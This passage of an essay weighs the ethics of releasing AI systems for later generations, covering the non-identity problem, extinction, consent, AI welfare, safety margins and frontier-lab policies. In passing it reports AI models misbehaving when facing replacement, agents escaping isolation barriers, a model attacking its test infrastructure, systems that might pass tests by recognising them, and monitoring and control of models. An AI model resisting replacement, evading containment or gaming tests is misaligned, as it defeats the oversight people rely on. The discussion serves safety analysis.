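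A disaster that kills 1,000 people leaves courts and elections intact, so the savings principle gives little reason to object to the release. A fault that let a small group seize the government would clearly violate the principle. Rawls's test may be more useful here than his principle. Hardly anyone would want earlier generations to have followed the rule "skip a safety measure if the victims will live fifty years from now". But Rawls designed the test for savings, and he mostly assumed that the number of future people was fixed. The test is a poor guide to extinction because the choosers already know that they exist.

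### Leaving enough

A sufficiency view requires the living to leave later people enough, though not necessarily as much as they have themselves. *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* defends a version in which future generations have enough if they can meet basic needs such as drinkable water, food and health care. The developer's fault could deprive people of all three.

How strongly this counts against the release depends on the version of the view. Strong sufficiency gives absolute priority to people who have too little, so a gain of $150 for each comfortable user could not justify the release, however many users there were. Weak sufficiency gives extra weight to the claims of people below the threshold, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh them.

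The main difficulty is where to put the threshold. Moving it slightly can turn a trivial loss into one that takes priority over everything else. Another difficulty arises when a developer can't protect everyone. Suppose it can either keep 1,000 people from falling just below the threshold or save 100 people from starving. If the aim is for as many people as possible to have enough, the developer should help the 1,000, which seems wrong. Many supporters of sufficiency therefore combine it with some priority for the worst off.

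### A right not to be put at risk

People who don't exist yet have no rights now, but they will have rights later, and present acts can violate them. For example, someone who buries broken glass in a wood may injure a child born years later. Some philosophers reply that people can hold a right only if they can demand or waive its enforcement, which excludes people in the remote future. Others think a person can hold a right as long as it protects one of their interests.

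It is harder to say whether a risk alone can violate a right. If only actual harm counts, there is a 90% chance that the careless developer violates nobody's right to life. But if every risk counts, nobody is allowed to drive a car. A workable right has to allow some risks, for example those that remain after reasonable precautions.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon offers one way to decide which risks are acceptable. He holds that an act is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019, *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*). Each person's objection counts separately, so the developer can't add up the small gains of 10 million users. It has to compare the $150 that one user would lose from a delay with the life that one victim would lose.

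But before the disaster, nobody knows who the victims will be. If 10 billion people are alive in fifty years, each has a 1-in-100-million chance of dying because of the fault. At $10 million a life, removing that chance is worth ten cents to each of them, so the user has the stronger objection when we judge people by their prospects. Judging them by their outcomes instead can reverse the answer. The same choice divides views about fair lotteries.

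The last column of the next table adds a case in which nobody dies, but 100 million well-off people each lose $100 fifty years from now. At the 3.1% discount rate given earlier, their total loss of $10 billion counts as a little over $2 billion, mainly because they will be richer than people today.

| Basis for the decision | 1,000 may die; delay costs $50 a user | 1,000 may die; delay costs $150 a user | Well-off people lose money; delay costs $150 a user |
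|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Delay | Release | Delay |
| Prioritarian sum | Delay | Delay if each death counts more than 1.5 times | Release if losses to richer people count half |
| Just savings principle | No clear objection to release | No clear objection to release | No clear objection to release |
| Strong sufficiency | Delay | Delay | Release |
| Separate objections, judged by outcomes | Delay | Delay | Release |
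| Separate objections, judged by prospects | Release | Release | Release |

### Why each generation passes costs on

Even people who agree about their duties may not carry them out. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls one reason the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes modest benefits for itself and the resulting harms build up into severe ones for its successors.

Suppose each of ten cohorts can skip safety work, which gains it one unit of welfare but takes half a unit from every later cohort. If they all skip it, the first cohort gains one unit, the third breaks even and the tenth loses 3.5 units. Together they lose 12.5 units. Yet each cohort does better for itself by skipping the work, because doing it would not undo the harm from earlier cohorts. Even the cohorts harmed most therefore have the same reason to skip it. The first cohort would also be worse off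 if every cohort did the work, so it would have no selfish reason to join an agreement to do so, even if all ten could meet.

Gardiner also warns of "moral corruption", the temptation to accept a weak argument because it excuses what people already want to do. A developer in a hurry may find it convenient to believe that later people will be rich enough to cope, or that better tools will solve the problem in time. The developer could also use the non-identity problem as an excuse.

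### The non-identity problem, step by step

Applied to the developer, the argument runs as follows:

1. If your parents had conceived a child at a different time, even a moment earlier or later, that child would very probably have grown from a different sperm or egg and would not have been you.
2. A six-month delay to a widely used AI system would change when people move, meet and have children. These changes spread, so after fifty years almost everyone conceived since the release date would be a different person.
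3. The younger victims would therefore almost certainly never have existed if the developer had delayed.
4. Their lives, though too short, were worth living.
5. The release was therefore not worse for them than the delay.
6. If an act is wrong only when it is worse for somebody, the developer did not wrong them.

The second step has some precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. An AI system that many people use to look for jobs or partners could affect far more births.

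The argument does not cover victims over 50, who were already alive at the release and so were harmed by the fault in the ordinary sense. The same is true of nearly everyone an AI system harms within a few years of its release, so the problem matters much more for birth cohorts than for deployment cohorts.

The developer may also get further chances to act. Suppose it discovers the fault after thirty years and says nothing. Victims who are 20 at that point exist whether or not it issues a warning, so its silence leaves them worse off than a warning would. George Sher similarly argues that a later failure to repair a historical injustice is a new wrong to people alive at the time. On this argument, the non-identity problem may excuse the original release but not leaving a known fault in place.

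### Replies to the problem

A few philosophers accept the conclusion. David Boonin suggests that it seems wrong only because people confuse these cases with ordinary ones, in which someone who suffers has usually become worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* replies that people who understand the difference still object. Its standard example, from Derek Parfit, is a community that uses up its natural resources for a slight gain and leaves people a few centuries later much worse off.

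Most replies instead reject the sixth step. On an impersonal view, the release is wrong because the people who live after it are worse off than the different people who would have lived otherwise. Total utilitarianism explains this easily, but it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one, as long as its total welfare was higher. A narrower principle avoids this conclusion by comparing only populations of equal size, so it doesn't apply when a policy changes how many people live.

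Other philosophers keep the idea that a wrong must have a victim but change the definition of harm. On the threshold conception, an act harms people if it leaves them below a level of welfare that others owe them, even if they would not otherwise have existed. The developer's victims can then complain that they lack the level of welfare everybody should have, without claiming that they would have been better off never existing.

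Parfit objected that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect waive such a complaint. Similarly, nobody thinks a surgeon wrongs an unconscious patient by opening their chest to save their life. But the surgeon acts for the patient's sake, whereas the developer skips the safety work for its own and its users' benefit. Some philosophers therefore see such cases as exploitation, which can be wrong even if the exploited person gains overall.

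The threshold conception also excludes some obvious harms. By this definition, a thief who steals a millionaire's car does no harm, because the owner still has more than enough. One solution is to combine the two definitions, so that an act can harm people either by making them worse off or by leaving them below the threshold.

The combined definition may give existing people a stronger claim. Suppose a developer can afford to protect only one group from a severe disability, either 1,000 people alive now or 1,000 people not yet conceived, whose identities depend on the decision. Parfit thought it made no difference which group the developer chose. On the combined definition, the disability would put both groups below the threshold, but it would also make the existing people worse off than they would have been without it. It is unsettled whether this second ground adds anything to the first.

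Another reply is to question the fifth step. Before the release, any particular later person has a tiny chance of being born, whatever the developer does. If that chance is about the same with or without the release, the fault lowers the welfare that the person can expect, so the release is worse for them when judged in advance. This reply works only if the decision does not make the person's birth more likely.

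### A damaged world and an empty one

A release can harm later people by leaving them a damaged world, or it can prevent them from existing at all. Suppose an AI system made everyone permanently infertile without shortening any life. The last people might live comfortably to old age, and no later cohort would exist to complain. The main views treat the two outcomes quite differently:

| View | Later people inherit a damaged world | No later people are born |
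|---|---|---|
| Harm means making someone worse off | Harms only people who would have existed anyway | Harms no later person |
| Harm means leaving someone below a threshold | Harms everyone below the threshold | Harms no later person |
| Possible people have claims to a good life | Benefits later people less than it could have | Fails to give them any benefit |
| Total utilitarianism | Bad in proportion to the welfare lost | Worse, if the damaged lives would still be good overall |

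If only threshold harm to later people counts, as in the second row, a world in which a billion people lack clean water is worse than one in which nobody is born, even if nearly all of the billion are glad to be alive. This consequence is awkward, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises a related problem. A view based only on rights and sufficiency may give no reason to prefer a future of flourishing people to a future without people. It concludes that rights can't account for everything people care about in the future.

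### Does extinction wrong people who are never born?

Beard and Kaczmarek think that people who never exist because of extinction can have a complaint against whoever caused it. They start from a suggestion Parfit made late in his career, that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. A developer that caused extinction would deny possible people this benefit. Among the living, failing to benefit someone can be a ground for complaint, and Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason to exclude people whose existence depends on the choice.

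Elizabeth Finneron-Burns disagrees, because if people are never created, nobody bears the burden of their absence. She also argues that existence is a condition for having interests, not an interest. The philosopher Johann Frick reaches a similar conclusion from the common belief that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. He points out that governments count the lives that safer roads save but ignore the descendants those people will have. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that governments may ignore these descendants only because nobody knows how their lives will go.

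A further objection is that nearly every act prevents somebody from existing, so almost everything would be wrong if each of these possible people had a full complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to exist could be weaker than the claims of people who do exist. This avoids the absurd result but may also make the claims useless to a follower of Scanlon, who compares objections one at a time. The objection of any living person burdened by safety measures might outweigh a weak claim, however many possible people had the same claim. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that their arguments would not force such a philosopher to change position.

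People who deny that extinction wrongs the unborn still have several reasons to prevent it. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns accepts two: the suffering or early death of people who already exist, and the psychological trauma of facing extinction. She denies that the loss of future lives or of civilisation wrongs anyone. Frick thinks humanity has a value of its own, separate from any individual's interests.

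Samuel Scheffler argues that the living have a reason of their own to care whether others come after them. Many activities, such as medical research and teaching, make sense to people partly because others will live after them. The prospect of extinction could make these activities seem pointless long before anybody died. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating a danger of extinction undermines people's security even if extinction never happens. Her argument is especially relevant to a risky AI release because it gives the living grounds to object to the risk itself, as well as to any harm that follows.

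In the infertility case, these reasons are weaker than they would be if an AI system killed everyone, because nobody dies early and the living lose mainly a sense of purpose and security. Anyone who still ranks the case among the worst things that could happen probably has to give weight to possible lives or to the value of humanity itself. A few people would welcome this outcome. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes an antinatalist view on which people ought to choose extinction even if later people would be happy.

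### Who has agreed to the risk?

A developer might avoid many of these disputes if the people it puts at risk had consented. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström observes that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of the people whose lives they may be risking.

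Häggström asks for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't conclude that everyone must consent individually. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse. If everyone on Earth could veto an AI release, one person could block it, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people richer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adds that a weaker rule should not be called informed consent, since some people would be unable to opt out.

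Choosing a company's product doesn't give the company permission to endanger the customer's neighbours, still less people born decades later. A customer who accepts the terms of service agrees at most to a risk to themselves, and even that consent may mean little if the company doesn't disclose the danger or if an employer requires the product.

The developer in the example could also claim that later people would have agreed, because they will enjoy the medicines and wealth that AI brings. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when an unconscious patient needs an operation, because they can't ask the patient and no safer treatment would do as well. But the developer could have waited six months, which was safer, so it would have to show that later people would accept skipping the safety work as well as the release.

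The non-identity problem makes hypothetical consent even less useful. Different people will be born depending on whether the developer releases now or waits. Whichever it chooses, the people born afterwards may be glad, because they would not otherwise exist, so their approval can't show which choice was right.

Democratic consent is also incomplete, because people who are not yet born cannot vote. A well-informed majority could endanger its successors for its own benefit. It might also approve each release separately without noticing how the risks add up. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance that continued AI development causes extinction. If voters instead accepted a 2% chance for every new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Consent to a series of releases therefore needs a limit on the total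 risk.

### Can later AI systems bear burdens?

The developer's decision could also affect later AI systems. If early developers neglect to give AI systems safe goals, later developers may have to confine systems they don't trust, watch them constantly and retrain them repeatedly. This would burden the systems only if they had welfare, meaning their lives could go well or badly for them.

Nobody knows whether any AI system has welfare or will have it. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that, under every major theory of well-being, near-future systems could realistically have it. Some of these theories require conscious pleasure and pain, while others require only desires that events can satisfy or frustrate. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, reports estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50% chance by 2050.

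Caution can be justified even when harm is uncertain. A company that thought a product had a 4.5% chance of causing severe pain to thousands of people would surely spend something to investigate the risk or prevent the harm. AI developers can run many copies of one model, so a mistake could affect an enormous number of beings before anyone noticed.

There are also good arguments on the other side. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe pain whether or not it feels any. Consciousness may depend on a living body or on other features that computers lack. The probabilities are opinions that no existing test could confirm. Large numbers of copies can also make almost any probability seem alarming. If each of a trillion conversations has a one-in-a-million chance of involving suffering, the expected number of cases is a million, even though the one-in-a-million figure might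 be a guess. Häggström similarly worries about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms.

Unjustified concern for AI systems would also harm people if it took money from those in need or made dangerous systems harder to control. Companies might cite their products' supposed interests to resist regulation. The uncertainty is therefore a much stronger reason for research and cheap precautions than for giving AI systems rights that would limit human control.

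AI systems also raise the non-identity problem in an extreme form. Training determines what a system wants and perhaps which system exists. If gentler training would have created a different system, then gentler training would not have been better for the system that exists. Developers can also train a system to approve of its treatment, so its consent would be weak evidence that the treatment is acceptable. A threshold conception of harm could still apply, but nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system falls below the threshold.

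### When safety measures may harm AI systems

In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examine how precautions that protect people from AI systems can conflict with precautions that protect the systems themselves. Developers confine AI systems, deceive them in tests, inspect their internal workings, change their goals and shut them down. Doing these things to people would raise serious ethical questions about imprisonment, privacy, manipulation and killing. Long, Sebo and Sims do not claim that current AI systems have the same interests as people. They argue that the tension is moderately strong if AI systems might have welfare, and that developers should look for measures that serve both safety and welfare.

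The conflict varies between measures. Honest communication with a model might help developers learn what it wants while respecting any interests it has. But testing whether a model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching usually requires deceiving it. Changing a model's goals early could spare it years of confinement, though some people would say the change itself wrongs the model. Developers could avoid the conflict by never building systems that might have welfare, but they don't know which systems those are.

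Weaker safety measures would not necessarily benefit AI systems either. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* points to an argument by Carl Shulman, a co-author of the cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes, that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. A system that seized power might care no more about other AI systems than about people. Both humans and AI systems could then benefit from keeping the first powerful systems under control, but this would not justify every way of treating those systems.

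Governments have done little to settle this question. According to MINT Lab, major policy documents, such as the 2025 Paris AI summit statement, barely mention digital minds, and some US states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about later models, but it did not promise to act on them.

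Anthropic justified its policy of preserving retired models' weights partly on safety grounds, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. It also said that users become attached to particular models and researchers can still learn from old ones. Preserving the weights is therefore worthwhile even if Claude has no welfare. If it does, a later cohort could run a retired model again and treat it better, as long as Anthropic or a successor still has the files.

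## How large should a safety margin be when the risk cannot be measured?

Real developers don't know the probability of a catastrophe, unlike the developer in the example, who knew there was a 10% chance that a fault would cut off a region's water and power. They have no past cases from which to estimate the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, and testing can rule out only fairly high failure rates. If a system behaves well in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). To show that fewer than one session in a million goes badly wrong, a developer would need about 3 million sessions without a serious failure. Even then, a system that recognised the tests might pass them all and still be dangerous.

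### How engineers set margins

Engineers worked with this kind of ignorance long before they could calculate the probability of a collapse. Their traditional tool is the safety factor, the ratio of a structure's strength to the largest load the designer expects. A lift cable that can hold 10 tonnes and is expected to carry at most 1 has a safety factor of 10. The factor allows for weak steel, overloaded lifts and mistakes in the designer's theory without requiring the designer to estimate how likely any of these is.

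However, the same safety factor can leave very different risks. Suppose a beam can hold 20 tonnes on average and its peak load averages 10 tonnes, which gives a safety factor of two. If load and strength both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, the beam fails in about 1 case in 5,000. If its strength has a standard deviation of 5 tonnes instead, it fails in about 1 case in 32.

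Many engineers therefore start from a numerical risk target and work back to the strength a structure needs. In a thesis on ageing quay walls, Roubos (2019) derived targets from several criteria, including the risk to one individual, the risk to a group and the most economical level of safety.

British safety law also requires companies to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which means a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a precaution would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, it would avoid five expected deaths. At $10 million a life, that is worth $50 million, so the company should pay $50 million and probably a good deal more, but it could refuse to pay $5 billion. The result depends on whose deaths the company counts. If it counts only its customers' deaths over the next year, the cost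 of a precaution that mainly protects people in 2050 will seem disproportionate.

Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both safety factors and probabilistic risk assessment. Probabilities are most useful for deciding which dangers to tackle first and for estimating how much a precaution achieves. In most applications, though, too much is uncertain for the calculation to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Structural engineers seem to agree in practice. Vrouwenvelder writes in *Reliability based structural design* that they also design for robustness, although a probability calculation should in principle cover every uncertainty.

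Most catastrophic risks from AI can't be given a meaningful probability, so a safety factor is the more natural tool. A developer could apply one to a model's capability. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out cyberattacks that would take an expert 40 hours. If the developer tests every six months and capability doubles every four months, the model's successors could become 2.8 times as capable between tests. If skilled users can also get twice as much out of a model as the testers did, the combined factor is about 5.7. The developer should then bring in its strictest safeguards when tests show a capability of about 7 hours rather than 40.

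Safety factors are harder to choose for AI than for bridges. Engineers have centuries of collapses to learn from, but *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that the real reserves of strength in most structures are still unknown because most never fall down. AI developers have a short record, and each new model differs from the last. Unlike a bridge, an AI system can also act to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's agents found ways around the barriers that were supposed to isolate them.

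### What uncertainty adds to a risk

A developer that estimates a risk should not treat its median estimate as the risk itself, because the average can be much higher. Suppose its median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so it thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 0.01% and 1%. If the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve (a lognormal distribution) and the risk can't exceed 100%, the average risk is about 1.2%, twelve times the median.

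The average is so high because the risk can exceed the median by much more than it can fall below it. If the true risk is ten times lower than the median, the developer has overestimated it by 0.09 percentage points, but if it is ten times higher, the developer has underestimated it by 0.9 percentage points. More than half of the average comes from the 2.3% chance that the true risk is above 10%.

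For a one-off decision the average is the right figure to use, since an even chance that the risk is 0% or 2% leads to as many expected deaths as a known risk of 1%. The next table shows how large a margin a developer would need if it would tolerate an average risk of 0.1%:

| One standard deviation is a factor of | Average risk if the median is 0.1% | Median that keeps the average at 0.1% | Margin needed |
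|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18% | 1 in 1,800 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 1 in 14,000 | 14 |
| 30 | 4.9% | 1 in 220,000 | 220 |

The required margin grows much faster than the uncertainty. A developer that is unsure by a factor of 30 would need evidence so strong that it could hardly remain that unsure after getting it. In practice, the developer has to learn more, weaken the system or hold it back. The size of the uncertainty is also a guess, and overconfident people will guess too low.

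Research helps because the developer can decide not to release the system if the true risk turns out to be in the upper part of the range. Research may lead to that finding, so it does not automatically lower the average.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is what the developer gains by being able to decide later. Suppose releasing a system would produce a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous and causes an irreversible loss of 150. Releasing it now has an expected value of 20 − (0.1 × 150) = 5. If waiting one period would reveal whether the system is dangerous, the developer would release only a safe system, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The option value is the difference, 4.

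In the following table each period is a cohort, and any loss falls on the second:

| Choice | First cohort | Second cohort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Release to a tenth of users first, if the loss is also a tenth as large | 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Release to a tenth of users first, if the loss is just as large | 1 | −6 | −5 |

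If the first cohort waits, it gives up 10 and the second cohort gains 14. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can miss the option of waiting if it asks only whether releasing now would do more good than harm. Here, releasing now does more good than harm if the chance of danger is below 13.3%, but waiting to learn whether the danger is real is better if that chance is above 7.1%.

Waiting helps only if the developer can learn whether the system is dangerous without releasing it. Otherwise, the developer faces the same gamble a period later with half the benefit, so it should release now. Releasing now is also better if tests would catch a dangerous system less than about 71% of the time and the developer would release any system that passed. Bostrom's test-based release policy likewise depends on tests being reliable enough. The last two rows add a limited release that reveals whether the system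 is dangerous. As with any staged release, this is a good substitute for waiting only if the harm grows with the number of users.

### Slow adoption or early trials?

Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree mainly about how people learn about its risks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn simply as time passes. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and sectors that have already adopted it may be unable to switch back.

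In one illustration, a planner starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming and, if it is, expects it after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that belief, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The disaster would cost a sector one to five times its output, and half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should then take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

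Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a planner who discounts the future at 4% a year loses little by postponing benefits that are growing at nearly 4%. By their formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18, but adoption of the faster-growing one then takes much longer to complete. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

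People alive at the start give up the most, since they get nothing from the technology for a decade or two. The planner accepts this because an irreversible mistake would burden everyone afterwards. Private firms would adopt sooner, since they bear only part of the damage.

The economist Joshua Gans questions the assumption about learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use AI. In his two-period model, using AI brings a benefit *b* per period, and with probability μ it also does damage *d*. If people can stop using it, and full use in the first period reveals the truth, early adoption is worth

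*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*,

where δ is the discount factor. Let *b* be 1, *d* be 4 and δ be 0.9. A planner with nothing to learn would adopt AI only if μ was below 25%. One who can learn by doing should adopt it up to about 39%, and accept a loss on average in the first period for the sake of better decisions in the second. (The manuscript prints a more permissive limit, but the formula above, which is its own, does not support it.)

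Gans compares adoption in the first period with what a planner would choose if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI without further evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not:

| | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

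The case for early trials is therefore strongest when a cohort can undo its choice. Gans argues that it is hard to predict in a laboratory how people will adapt. For instance, generative AI may discourage students at first because it disrupts the usual assessments, but later give them new ways to learn, and a short trial would show only the discouragement.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of learning by doing. When the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, it saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It suspended access, built new tests and added monitoring before letting a limited group use the model again. This supports Gans's argument that real use is necessary, but the use was small and the company could end it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), Gans himself recommends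 small experiments over a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit them.

Gans also suggests that governments could pay for research on other AI designs before anybody needs them, which would give later cohorts more options without making the first one wait. If everyone builds the same kind of AI, a cohort that discovers a serious fault in it may have nothing else to switch to. He cites nuclear power as an example of this danger, because early military requirements shaped the reactor designs that civilian operators were left with.

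### Weitzman's argument about extreme losses

These calculations all assume a loss of known size. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued, about climate change, that when people know little about how bad things could get, the worst cases may matter more than all the others together. Limited evidence leaves a "fat tail", in which larger losses are less likely than smaller ones, but not by enough to make them unimportant. Suppose each loss ten times as large is a fifth as likely:

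| Loss | Chance | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.016% | 1.6 |

Each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the expected loss has no limit if the table continues forever. If each larger loss were instead a twentieth as likely as the one before, each row would add half as much as the last, and the total could never exceed 0.2. In Weitzman's version, which concerns welfare, even a small chance of ruin could justify giving up nearly everything to avoid it, because losing a little more hurts people enormously when they have almost nothing left.

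The strongest objection is that the loss has a limit. William Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman's result depends on treating the approach of ruin as infinitely bad, and that societies don't behave as if they believed this; for instance, they spend modest sums on watching for asteroids. Weitzman had allowed for a limit, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is set. In the table, a limit of 100 gives an expected loss of 0.7, and a limit of 10,000 gives 3.1.

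For AI, the limit on the size of the loss depends on which cohorts count. The death of everyone now alive would be an enormous but finite loss, and the loss of all later generations could be many times larger. Weitzman's argument gives no basis for choosing between these limits, and it also applies to delaying AI if advanced AI might prevent some other catastrophe. It implies that a developer can't set a margin for catastrophes by studying moderate accidents, because most of the expected loss may come from events unlike any of them.

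### The precautionary principle

Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio agreed that, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. Few people would dispute this version of the precautionary principle, but it does not specify how much precaution is enough. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe.

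The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle prohibit every option, including inaction. Releasing an AI system might cause a catastrophe, but delaying it might lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented. If the developer has to prove that the release is safe, those who want a pause should have to prove that the pause is safe.

Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower principle. Under it, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, the other options could end unacceptably, and they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. This avoids Sunstein's objection in many cases. With AI, though, whether the last condition holds depends on the cohort. People born in 2100 would lose little from a ten-year delay, but someone who is 80 and seriously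 ill might lose their only chance of a cure, so for them the worst case of a delay is also death.

### What risk would be tolerable?

Regulators in older industries set explicit risk targets. US nuclear regulators aim for less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of severe core damage per reactor each year, and aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In 2024 Leonie Koessler and two colleagues proposed that AI developers set similar limits on risk and use them to choose capability thresholds, which would then guide most decisions. They thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable for developers to base release decisions on them directly. Their proposal combines the two engineering methods by using a numerical risk target to set a limit that is easier to test.

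The estimates that exist are far above such targets. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts to suppose that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks of AI. Even then, five risks kept a chance of catastrophe above 10% by 2030, and none of the 24 fell below 5%:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with these efforts |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% (21.5% without) |
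| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% (21% without) |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% (18% without) |

Saeri and colleagues say many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A 12% chance over five years is about 2.5% a year, or 250 times the nuclear target.

The comparison is rough because the survey also counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. That is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and single hurricanes have cost more. An expert thinking of such a loss could answer 12% without expecting anything close to a million deaths. The experts also had to decide for themselves what counted as "pragmatic" efforts. Their answers are better evidence about the effect of ordinary precautions, which they expected to reduce the largest risks by less than half. A developer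 that wanted a tenfold margin would need much stronger precautions than these.

Because the experts looked only five years ahead, a policy that postponed a catastrophe from 2029 to 2031 would look like a complete success.

### A pledge to pause, and its end

Developers' policies name dangerous capabilities and list the safeguards that a model with each capability needs, and they mostly avoid probabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards were inadequate. Such a rule can protect later cohorts because it stops the company from building the next model on one it can't control.

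Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would now pause for that reason only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tan's model of two rivals, in which holding back makes nobody safer, helps explain the change.

However, the new condition removes the protection when the race is closest, which is also when every company has the most reason to cut its testing short. Present users lose some protection, but they can switch products or press for regulation. Later cohorts relied more on the pause, and whether they get one now depends on how far ahead Anthropic is.

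### Acting on what a company cannot rule out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in a dangerous field, the company must "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment. If it reaches Critical, the company must also do so during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

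On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. If it had waited for proof before acting, the work could have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days.

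A "cannot rule out" standard works like a safety factor because OpenAI responds to the upper end of what it thinks possible, without needing a probability. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule for monitoring alerts. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. The monitoring that provides this margin uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

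The trigger determines when stronger safeguards begin, but the company must still judge whether they are good enough for a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that they were, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The evidence included a test in which the model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past this safeguard at least once.

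OpenAI has other safeguards besides chain-of-thought monitoring. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all of them, but if they all miss the same attacks because of a shared weakness, one in ten does. A less revealing chain of thought could weaken both the monitoring and the alignment tests, so the true safety margin is probably smaller than it would be if the safeguards failed independently.

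These safeguards help protect OpenAI's users and outsiders whom the model might attack. They protect later cohorts less, because those cohorts may face similarly capable models from companies that have none of these safeguards.

### Pauses and a release that did not happen

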